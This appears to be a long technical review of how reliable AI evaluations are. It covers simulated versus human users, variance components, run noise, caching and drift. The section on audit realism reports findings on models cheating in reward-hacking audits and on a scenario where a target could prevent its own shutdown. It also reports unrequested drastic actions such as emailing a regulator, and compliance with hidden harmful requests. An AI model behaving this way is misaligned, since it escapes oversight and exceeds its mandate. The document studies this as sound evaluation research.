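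In the closest comparison, the personalised model beat the pooled one by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, which is barely statistically significant. That standard error assumes that a person's four ratings of the same model are independent once the person's general generosity is removed. If person-by-model interaction made up more than about 7% of the residual, the difference would no longer be significant. A person-by-topic interaction would have the opposite effect, because it cancels out when the models are compared. The conclusion that personal tailoring helped therefore depends partly on variance components that the published analysis doesn't estimate.

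#### Sycophancy scored by an outside rater

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score every transcript for sycophancy from 1 to 10, so differences between participants can't come from some of them scoring more strictly than others. The variance between participants was 0.55 and the residual variance was 1.50. The standard deviation between participants was therefore 0.74 points, which is more than the 0.50-point increase in sycophancy from fine-tuning on people's preferences. Some people drew more sycophantic replies from every model, through how they wrote or what they chose to discuss.

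The judge's own inconsistency explains little of the residual. When it scored 50 of the conversations three times each, its scores agreed almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the residual must therefore come from real differences between conversations, as measured by this one judge.

### Repeating the experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues then ran the same experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. For each participant, GPT-4o received that person's demographic details, self-description and stated wishes for how an AI should behave. In one version, it only read the person's four transcripts from a trial and predicted how that person would rank the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with all four models before ranking them.

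Averaged over 1,855 trials, the rankings from simulated users who held their own conversations put the models in the same order as people's rankings did. The correlation between the models' overall strengths in the two sets of rankings was 0.98. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only four models. If they were a random sample of models, the 95% interval would run from about 0.33 to almost 1. The simulated users who only read transcripts swapped the top two models, although their correlation with people was 0.99.

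Predicting one person's ranking was much harder. The table uses Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The third row is derived from how often people preferred each model to each of the others.

| How the prediction was made | Kendall's tau | Favourite model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
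| The same average ranking for everyone | about 0.18 | about 31% |
| GPT-4o read the person's own conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| The person's own ratings from the same trial | 0.57 | 69% |

Predicting the average ranking for every participant, without using the profiles, would have been more accurate than GPT-4o was with its own conversations. The simulated users reproduced the average differences between the models but almost none of the interaction between model and person. An evaluator can use such users to estimate which of several clearly different models people prefer overall, but the results provide very little information about which kinds of people a model suits.

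A correlation of 0.57 is a high standard for the simulations, because it measures how well a person's ratings match the ranking that the same person had just given to the same conversations. Someone who held new conversations a week later would probably agree less with their earlier ranking, so part of the gap between 0.57 and 0.11 would exist even with a perfect simulation.

Comparing the two versions also helps separate the interlocutor's effect from the rater's. When GPT-4o rated a person's own transcripts, only the rater had changed, and tau fell to 0.22. Replacing the conversations as well lowered it to 0.11. In this study, GPT-4o was a poor substitute for people mainly because it judged the conversations differently than they did.

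Some of that poor judgement came from the order of the transcripts. When GPT-4o had held the conversations itself, it ranked the first-listed model best in 45% of trials and the last-listed model best in 7%. People chose the models in those positions 24% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this added noise to individual rankings without favouring any model. With a fixed order, the position effect would have been far larger than the real differences between the models.

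#### Models behave differently with simulated users

The same models scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy with simulated users than with people. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by only slightly more (0.50 points), so comparing a fine-tuned model tested on people with an untuned model tested on simulated users could hide most of the effect of fine-tuning. The models also gave more specific answers (by 0.85 points) and expressed more opinions (by 1.25 points) with simulated users.

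One likely reason is that the simulated users wrote very differently. GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages as well as the models':

| Trait of the user's messages (1–10) | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy toward the model | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the model as a friend or peer | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Disclosing personal views and experiences | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |

The conversations also developed differently. Kirk and colleagues examined how each side's sycophancy predicted the other's in conversations of at least three user messages with the two fine-tuned models. With people, a one-point increase in the sycophancy of a user message predicted a reply that was 0.15 points more sycophantic. With simulated users, it predicted a reply that was 0.08 points less sycophantic. The effect from model to user was the same size in both cases (0.06 points).

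Differences in the range of scores may explain part of this reversal. About 90% of people's conversations had the lowest possible score for user sycophancy, so the human result describes a neutral user becoming slightly flattering. The simulated result describes an already flattering user becoming more so, and a model could plausibly respond warmly to a little praise but with more restraint to a lot. Whatever the cause, subtracting 0.41 points from every simulated score would correct the average but not the turn-by-turn pattern.

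Simulated users were also much more alike than people were. They preferred general policy debates such as universal basic income or remote work, while people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most and the simulated ones were similar to each other. In a G-study, a narrow set of simulated users will tend to show less variance between interlocutors, and less interaction between interlocutor and model, than real users would, so the evaluation will look more reliable than it is.

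Newer simulated users may do better, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and giving it a written profile is a simple method. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order of models, starting conversations from current news and adjusting simulated users until their style resembles people's.

### People and simulated users on customer-service tasks

Task benchmarks can also avoid mixing up interlocutor and rater by having a program do the scoring. In τ-bench, the score doesn't depend on the customer's opinion, but on whether the customer-service agent made the right changes to a database and gave the customer the required information.

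*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, with three runs each, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After subtracting run noise, the standard deviation between customer models is about 4 percentage points. The study tested only one agent, so this figure can't show whether changing the customer would change how agents rank.

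They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of these tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks on which GPT-4o had never succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks on which it always had. Its average with simulated customers on these 18 tasks is therefore 50%, which is the figure to compare with the 45.2% it achieved with American participants. The range of 67–76% comes from the full set of tasks, which is easier.

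The small overall difference combines larger ones in both directions. The agent's success rate with Americans was 31% on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from selection. An agent with a true success rate of 15% will fail five times in a row 44% of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group had true success rates above zero. But selection can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The average over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so the agent should have done better on a second attempt at tasks where it scored 60% through bad luck.

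Success also depended on who the customer was. The table gives the agent's success rate with American speakers of two dialects.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49% | 41% |
| 35–54 | 52% | 40% |
| 55 and over | 52% | 33% |
| All ages | 51% | 39% |

The difference between dialects remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 members, so the size of the largest gap is uncertain. Differences between the four countries were not significant. Simulated customers were also a worse guide to the success of African American Vernacular English speakers than to that of Standard American English speakers. Across the six difficulty levels, the gap between human and simulated success averaged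 20 percentage points for the former and 12 for the latter.

All of these results come from one agent, which was already old at the time of the study. A newer agent might handle different dialects equally well, or it might have the same problem. Finding out would require testing several agents, each with customers from every group.

#### Repeating a live human study

Earlier researchers simulated users with rules and statistical models, mostly to train dialogue systems. Now that language models play users in so many evaluations, it is more important to know how much human results would change with a different group of people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in three batches, and each batch worked through the same 165 τ-bench tasks.

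They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates at each level. The rates differed by an average of 8 percentage points between batches of people. With around 33 tasks per level, chance alone would produce a difference of roughly 7 to 10 points, so this is not evidence of a real difference between the batches. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from the human rates by about 10 points, which makes GPT-4o, the best simulated user on this measure, hard to distinguish from another batch of people. With the other simulated users listed in the main results, the difference was 10 to 22 points.

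The simulated users' behaviour was much easier to tell apart from people's. The study scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, combining measures of conversational style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task success and ratings. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best of 31 simulated users, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated users were generally too polite and cooperative, gave all the necessary information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake.

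People also rated their conversations, and language models rated the same transcripts. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the length of the scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of that length. Since the conversations were the same, this difference comes entirely from the raters. The verdict of the program that checks the database was only weakly related to how satisfied people were.

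### When all the simulated users share a bias

The earlier sections treated disagreement between simulated users as the error to reduce. These human studies suggest another error, the difference between the average simulated user and the average person. This difference can be large even when simulated users agree closely with each other.

For one model, the error in its average score from n simulated users has three parts:

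error = b + bₘ + (average of n individual deviations)

Here b is a bias that raises or lowers every model's score equally, and bₘ is an extra bias for that particular model. Adding simulated users shrinks only the last part, so bₘ still distorts comparisons between models, although b cancels out.

The worked example in the section on decision studies, with four interlocutors, ten scenarios and three raters, had a model variance of 0.40, a relative error of 0.077 and a coefficient of 0.84. If bₘ has a variance of 0.05 across models, the coefficient for claims about how the models treat people falls to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.077 + 0.05) = 0.76. Even unlimited simulated users, scenarios and raters could raise it only to 0.89.

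An evaluator without human data would never see this bias. As with test-awareness, the G-study would count it as signal, and the coefficient would be 0.45 / 0.527 = 0.85.

The size of this bias seems to depend on how different the models are. In PRISM-X, people's rankings gave the four models between a 17% and a 31% chance of coming first, and the simulated estimates were typically off by only about one percentage point. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found larger disagreements. It tested six simulated users on 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on apps, designs and other projects, and used each simulated user to rank nine agents.

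The best simulated user's ranking of the nine agents had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with a ranking based on real users' reactions, meaning it put 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulated user that behaved most like people overall, played by Claude Sonnet 5, reached only 0.44, or 10 pairs in the wrong order. Nine agents are too few to say with confidence which simulated user ranks best, but lifelike behaviour didn't guarantee a good ranking.

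One pair of conversations shows how a simulated user can hide a difference between agents. The user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files for the logo and banner, while the other delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Tests of simulated users can miss this kind of fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave a simulated user ten different faults, such as approving broken work or forgetting the user's requirements. Test methods from three earlier studies each detected five or six of them, but none detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, which is the interaction that distorts a ranking. The team's own method detected all ten, although the team had also designed the faults.

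#### A harder simulated user is not necessarily a better one

Simulated users can be too cooperative, but one that produces lower scores isn't necessarily more realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* treats the lower success rate with UserLM-8b as the more realistic estimate because UserLM-8b writes more like real users. Its opening messages were about as varied as people's, with 95% unique words, compared with 94% for people and 74% for GPT-4o.

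On τ-bench, however, Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored UserLM-8b at 62.0 on their index and GPT-4o at 71.2. UserLM-8b reacted to errors more like people do, but shared information much less like they do. Both findings can be true, because UserLM-8b learned from ordinary chats with ChatGPT, and a customer with specific instructions is a different kind of user. If an assistant scores low with a simulated user, that user may be realistic or may be confusing in ways that people are not, and only human results on the same tasks can show which.

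### Audits that don't resemble real use

Automated audits are another example of a shared bias, because the situations that auditor models invent often look artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript from real use and asked which was real. The judge chose the audit 4.6% of the time for standard Petri audits of reward hacking, compared with the 50% expected if audits were indistinguishable from real use.

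Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this rate to 32.8% but didn't significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. This is weak evidence that an audit can look artificial and still measure the right behaviour, because each condition had only 50 audits. If the target cheated in about half of them, a change of up to 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

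Realistic materials helped much less when the situation was implausible. In an audit where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never mistook the transcript for real use, even with the extra materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding the materials as well raised it to 19%. These low rates are partly due to the judge, which was also less likely to rate real conversations as real when they involved harmful requests.

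*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer targets. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote several drafts of each action, revised them using criticism from a copy of the target and kept the most realistic one. The final column shows how the judges' scores for concerning behaviour changed.

| Target | Standard audits judged real | Revised audits judged real | Concerning behaviour |
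|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

The direction of the change depended on the target model, so the bias is model-specific. Judging by the transcripts, this seems to be because the revised audits were less blunt and built up more gradually. In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stop and could not reach a human, and the revised audits no longer created that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused obviously harmful requests in the standard audits but more often went along when the harm was hidden in routine work. Both Claude models also gave in more readily to a sympathetic user who pushed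 back once.

Some of the change may come from the method, because the revised audits followed their original instructions less closely. This was especially true with GPT-5.5, whose criticism often led the auditor away from the behaviour it was meant to test. But GPT-5.5's score also fell in the audits that stayed on topic. The revised audits were still far from the 50% that would make them indistinguishable from real use, so the remaining bias could be in either direction.

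### Using people to check simulated users

An evaluator can measure the bias by running a smaller human study alongside the simulated one. Every target model talks to both people and simulated users about the same topics, and the same raters score all the transcripts. The analysis treats user type (human or simulated) as a fixed facet. The main effect of user type is the general bias, and its interaction with the model is the model-specific bias.

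Based on the variances in PRISM-X, estimating the difference between two models' average ratings with a standard error of 2 points out of 100 would take about 240 people, each talking to both models once. A study of that size could confirm a difference like the nearly 6 points between the base model and the best model in PRISM-X, but not the 1.5 points between the top two.

Using human participants need not be expensive. PRISM-X paid its participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes each, or about £5,500 in total. That is 65 pence per conversation, including the ratings and surveys but not recruitment fees or the researchers' time. The cost is similar to the earlier estimate of 60 cents for a ten-turn chat between two expensive models, although the PRISM-X conversations were short.

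In many alignment evaluations, the obstacle to using human participants is ethical rather than financial. Researchers cannot responsibly recruit people in a manic episode to see whether a chatbot encourages them, and a healthy volunteer acting the part is another kind of simulated user. The closest available evidence is real conversations that users have agreed to share. Kissane and colleagues used some from users in vulnerable situations as a standard of realism. Evaluators can also send the opening messages from such conversations to new models, but this tests only the first reply.

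## Scenario, wording, repetition and date

A second conversation often gets a different score from the first, even with the same target model and simulated user. The second conversation may use a new scenario, reword the same scenario, repeat the same scenario and wording, or repeat them months later, after the provider has changed the model behind the same name. Evaluators sometimes treat all of these as "repeats", but each needs its own design.

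### Telling the four apart

An evaluator can separate the effects of scenario, wording, repetition and date by comparing pairs of conversations that differ in a known way. Half the average squared difference between the two scores in each pair estimates the variance from everything that differed between the conversations. The table uses invented figures for one model's sycophancy scores, on a scale of 1 to 10.

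| What differs within each pair | Half the average squared difference | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| Run only | 0.50 | Run: 0.50 |
| Run and wording | 0.60 | Wording: 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Run, wording and scenario | 1.00 | Scenario: 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Run and date | 0.65 | Date: 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 |

Every new conversation is also a new run, so all four rows include run noise. An evaluator who skips the plain repeats can't subtract this noise and will mistake some of it for an effect of wording, scenario or date. A study of change over time therefore needs at least two runs on each date.

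*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) varies the wording by using six paraphrases of each of 30 questions about a trait. Paraphrases of the same question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan counts questions rather than paraphrases as the independent units. If answers to paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 paraphrases would provide only about as much information as 51 unrelated questions.

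In a conversation, only the system prompt and the opening message can be reworded in this way. Differences in the wording of the simulated user's later messages are part of the run noise.

### How two runs come apart

A language model writes each word in response to everything before it. If the third message mentions a deadline in one run but not in another, all later messages are responding to different histories in the two runs. A second run therefore gives the judge a different conversation to score, rather than a repeat measurement of the first.

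In the FIGS reruns, only 2% of pairs were essentially the same conversation. If a split were equally likely at each of the ten messages, the chance would have to be about 32% per message to leave so few pairs together, and the average split would come at about the third message. This roughly matches the results of Pulipaka and colleagues, in which a model compared the transcripts and placed the average split between messages 2.6 and 4.2, depending on how the conversations differed.

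| How the two runs differed | Sycophancy scenarios | Cold-reply scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The target behaved differently on the trait being scored | 38% | 24% |
| The conversation took another path, but the target behaved the same | 35% | 62% |
| Only details or wording differed, if anything | 27% | 14% |

The comparing model attributed 69% of the splits to the simulated user, 21% to the target and 10% to both. The simulated user's instructions contribute to this because they let it raise its points in any order and improvise in one turn. Much of the apparent inconsistency in the target may therefore come from the simulated user.

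The judge gave the two runs different pass/fail verdicts in 29% of the sycophancy pairs. The verdicts differed in 25% of pairs even when the comparing model found no difference in the target's behaviour. Either the comparing model missed some differences, or many transcripts were so close to the pass mark that trivial changes affected the verdict.

The disagreement rate also gives a rough estimate of the run component. Two runs of a scenario with failure chance p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the run variance, so 29% disagreement implies an average run variance of 0.145. The total variance for each of these models is about 0.24. Runs therefore account for about 60% of one model's variance in sycophancy verdicts, and scenarios for about 40%.

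Overall rates were steadier than individual results, as they were with Bloom's repeated scenarios. Only 49–62% of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict in all three runs, but each model's failure rate over 100 scenarios varied by 3–5 percentage points, and the models' ranking never changed.

Some of the scenario component comes from the topic. Averaged over eight models, the sycophancy rate was 57% in scenarios about family and friends, and 30% in those about science and technology. The intended severity of the scenarios made almost no difference: the rate was 46.5% at low severity and 48.6% at high severity. A small evaluation should therefore balance its scenarios by topic before balancing them by severity.

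The websites a model retrieves can also differ more between runs as a conversation goes on. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated shopping conversations 15 times for each of ten prompts and measured the overlap between the websites retrieved in different runs. The overlap fell from 0.39 in the first turn to 0.19 in the second and 0.08 in the third, and was 0.09 in the fourth.

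However, divergence doesn't have to keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that the distance between a model's replies and those of a reference model levelled off over a conversation. This isn't the same as the distance between two runs, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a 40-turn conversation is twice as noisy as a 20-turn one.

#### Temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but its replies to the same prompt can still differ because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. These errors can change which token is picked, and one changed token can alter the rest of the reply.

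Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three coding models on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each configuration. Even at temperature zero, success rates varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and only 20.4% at zero. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that in psychological tests of language models, the settings with the most repeatable answers may be the least representative of ordinary use.

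A perfectly repeatable target would give the same reply to the same message, but conversations would still vary between runs because the simulated user would send different messages. If the simulated user were perfectly repeatable too, every rerun of a scenario would produce the same transcript, so the measured run noise would be zero. Even then, a small change to the opening message could lead to a very different conversation and score.

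### Instructions spread over several turns

Another line of research, begun by Laban and colleagues in *Lost in Conversation* (2025), compares giving a model a complete instruction in one message with giving it the same instruction piece by piece. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was spread over several turns. *SeDT* (2026) reports that most of the problem was inconsistency, with models' aptitude (performance in good runs) falling by 16% and their unreliability (the gap between good and bad runs) rising by 112%.

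Two later studies repeated this kind of test and proposed different remedies. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) ran every case five times and still found a large gap between the two formats, including for a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering. Performance recovered when another model first rewrote the user's fragments as one explicit instruction. The study attributes the gap to the ambiguity of the fragments rather than to any inherent instability in multi-turn conversations.

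*Found in Conversation* (2026) ran each case ten times with five models, some of them small, giving about 1,000 conversations per model and condition. Training a model on its own single-turn behaviour largely closed the gap. Both studies predate the strongest current models, so the original 112% is a poor guide to how much those models vary between runs.

If ambiguity is the main cause, run noise depends on how much a scenario leaves open. Two models could then differ in consistency on vague requests but hardly at all on precise ones. Pulipaka and colleagues added names, documents and figures to their scenarios to keep repeated conversations on the same subject. Such details will reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs, but may remove the vagueness that causes problems in real use.

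### Runs and scenarios in EVA-Bench

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) measured both components directly in *EVA-Bench*, which tests voice agents in spoken conversations with a simulated caller. It has 213 scenarios about airline bookings, human resources and IT support. The main comparison covered 12 systems, with five runs per scenario. For four of the systems, a judge also scored each run three times, and the researchers estimated the variance components separately for each system.

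| Metric | Scored by | Scenario | Trial | Repeated judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to policy and data | Judge | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Progress of the conversation | Judge | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Conciseness | Judge | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Task completion | Program | 33–47% | 53–67% | – |
| Turn-taking | Program | 7–22% | 78–93% | – |

Across the nine metrics, trials accounted for 40–80% of the variance when a judge did the scoring and 53–100% when a program did. Trials contributed more than scenarios on every metric. The only exception for an individual system was GPT-Realtime-1.5's faithfulness, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% and trials for 40.4%.

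Bogavelli and colleagues interpret the trial component as randomness in the agent's behaviour, but the caller also varies between trials. They regenerated 12% of conversations because the simulated caller made errors, almost always by straying from its instructions. Regenerating these conversations removes the clearest errors but not the ordinary variation in what the caller says. That variation may be smaller than in FIGS, because EVA-Bench gives each caller a decision tree to follow.

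#### Shares with different denominators

A second analysis pooled the four systems. The interaction between system and scenario accounted for 4–18% of the variance, with a median of 11%, and was statistically significant in all 22 combinations of metric and subject area. Some scenarios were therefore unusually hard for particular systems.

Run noise seems much smaller in this analysis because the total variance now includes differences between systems. For turn-taking in the airline scenarios, the residual was 32% of the variance, whereas trials had accounted for 78–93% within each system. Differences between systems made up 63% of the total. Of the remaining 36.8%, scenarios contributed 0.6 percentage points, the interaction 4.2 and the residual 32.0. The residual is therefore 87% of the remainder, in line with the within-system figures.

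The scenario component for a single system also combines the difficulty shared by all systems (0.6%) with the interaction between system and scenario (4.2%), which is the part that affects rankings.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a study of coding agents, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that about 54% of the variance in scores on scientific tasks came from repeating the same configuration. The total variance is similarly broad here, since it includes differences between agents with different models, instructions and time limits, so the 54% can't be compared with EVA-Bench's within-system shares.

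#### How many trials are enough

For task completion in the 50 airline scenarios, the model accounted for 3.3% of the variance, the interaction for 11.5% and the residual for 57.9%. One trial per scenario gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.70, and five trials raise it to 0.88. Running 250 different scenarios once each would give 0.92 with the same number of conversations. These figures come from only four systems and a fixed simulated caller. Still, adding scenarios improves the coefficient more than repeating them, even though differences between trials cause most of the variance here.

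Bogavelli and colleagues justified their number of trials by repeatedly sampling one to four of their five trials and measuring how much the results varied. The middle 95% of overall accuracy pass rates spanned 0.085 with one trial and 0.034 with three. They considered three trials enough for their tests with accents and background noise, and used five in the main comparison.

This method makes the results look too stable. Any two draws of three trials from the same five share at least one trial. There is only one way to draw all five, so the range for five trials is always zero. After a correction for drawing from such a small set, the ranges are about 0.05 for three trials and 0.04 for five.

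With five trials, trial noise alone gives the difference between two systems a 95% margin of about ±0.03. That is precise enough to detect the gaps of 0.1 to 0.6 that the researchers cite. But the top two systems had pass rates of 0.504 and 0.490, a gap of 0.014, which is about half the margin.

### Wording and hidden pipeline error

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates how much error comes from wording, test items, judges and repeats. Its data come from single replies and votes rather than conversations with a simulated user.

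One analysis used 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and varied the wording of the instructions to three judges. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the error variance, differences between responses for 20.8%, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for 16.7%. Wording had almost no effect on average (less than 0.5%), but it affected some judges more than others, which accounted for 12.4%.

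On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the tested models themselves received the reworded instructions. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions, and wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the error variance. Messing excluded a fifth version, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. The size of the wording component therefore depends heavily on which versions the evaluator counts as the same test.

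System prompts raise the same problem. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two further prompts that asked for accuracy, one of 60 words and one of 164. Grok 4.6 gave cold replies in 50% of scenarios with the short prompt and 28% with the long one, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 40% and 32%. The two models switched order, but with 100 scenarios per model and prompt, this could be chance. The longer prompt also explicitly allowed some warmth, so the prompts differed in instruction as well as wording.

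#### What Messing's percentages measure

Messing's object of measurement is the average score over a set of items, such as the percentage of safe responses, so the main effects of judges and items count as error. The 43.8% for judges is a reason for caution about absolute safety rates rather than rankings. The analysis has no term for the interaction between judge and tested model, so it can't show whether another judge would rank the models differently.

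The percentages also describe error in the average score. Repeats of the same rating contribute less than 0.5% because the average covers so many of them. EVA-Bench's 40–80% for trials describes single scores, so the two figures don't conflict.

For the safety data, Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of their instructions, instead of one of each, would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five versions and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The usual standard errors, which ignore judges and wording, were 53–70% too small in the safety data and in a study of political ideology.

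Messing also compared models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents. The benchmark's published error bars are based only on reruns of the same 89 tasks, so they show how far a score would move if the evaluator repeated exactly the same test. By that standard, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard differ. None of the pairs differed once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model.

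### Testing again on a later date

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) has the right design for separating run effects from date effects, though it uses ratings instead of conversations. Its models rated the same items twice a day for 30 days. For every model, ratings from consecutive days differed more than ratings from the same day did, by an extra 0.08 to 0.20 points for presidential actions.

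Ratings 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus. On any one day, these models differed from the others by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The drift was smaller than the differences between models, but large enough to obscure a close comparison.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a retest of alignment conversations. In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience from 14 opening prompts. They compared the results with those the SpiralBench project had published in August for the same prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as protective behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model had the same name in OpenAI's API.

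ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates. A change in the simulated user or the judge is therefore a less likely explanation, since such a change would have had to affect only one of the two models. But the August conversations came from another team, and the comparison has no same-day repeats. It is good evidence of a very large change, but it can't be used to estimate how much scores normally move from month to month.

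Results can also depend on how the evaluator accesses the model. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. If one test uses the API and a later one uses the website, the difference in results can be mistaken for an effect of date.

#### Fixed versions can change too

Choosing a dated version of a model removes the most obvious cause of change, but perhaps not every cause. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed version in June and August. One component of its bias halved while another stayed the same. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs, but in 100% of runs in the closest configuration the researchers could recover in August.

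Turning reasoning on or off can change an alignment score considerably. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to the test questions seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although both sets of runs used the same dated version of GPT-4o. The researchers checked the protocol and the version name and inferred that the model had been updated without notice. A fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.

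Scores don't always change over time. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality test stayed stable over about four months and two versions. No published study appears to repeat alignment conversations on several dates with more than one run per date, so the usual size of the date component for sycophancy or similar traits is unknown.

Measuring the change in a model's failure rate between two dates would not require a large study. With the run noise found in FIGS, running the same 100 sycophancy scenarios once on each date would give a 95% margin of about ±11 percentage points. Two runs on each date would reduce the margin to about ±7.5 points. The evaluator should also test a self-hosted open-weight model on both dates as a control. Its weights can't change, so if its scores shift by more than run noise would explain, the simulated user, the judge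 or the test software has probably changed.

### Cached replies

A rerun may return an old reply, because some test software and intermediary services store a model's replies and reuse them when the same request is repeated. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to account for caching when they test reliability. Prompt caching, which many providers offer, is usually harmless here because it reuses only the processing of a repeated input, and the model still generates a new reply.

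Stored replies make run noise look smaller than it is. If every rerun is a copy, the estimated run component is zero, and the chance variation in the one real run is counted in the scenario component or the interaction between model and scenario. In a conversation, the copying stops when the simulated user first writes something new, so transcripts that match word for word for several turns and then diverge are a warning sign of stored replies.

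At ordinary temperatures, long identical replies are strong evidence of caching. Even if two runs had a 95% chance of agreeing on each token, they would have only about a 1 in 28,000 chance of agreeing on all 200 tokens of a reply. The evaluator can search for exact duplicates among the target's first replies, where the input is most likely to be the same. Reruns that finish almost instantly or repeat an earlier response's ID also suggest caching.

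At temperature zero, identical replies are normal, so only the timing and identification numbers can show whether a reply was cached. A more direct check is to turn off caching in the test software and rerun a few scenarios. If the evaluator can't turn it off, adding a random code to the system prompt makes each request unique. The code slightly changes the wording, so every target model should get one in every run.

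## Human and model raters

Two raters often give the same transcript different marks. The disagreement can come from four sources, only some of which can change a ranking of models.

| Rater effect | Example | Effect on a ranking when the same raters mark every model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One judge marks everything a point lower than the others do. | None, because every model loses the same amount. |
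| Inconsistency on rereading | A judge gives the same transcript a 3 today and a 5 tomorrow. | Adds noise, which shrinks as the number of transcripts grows. |
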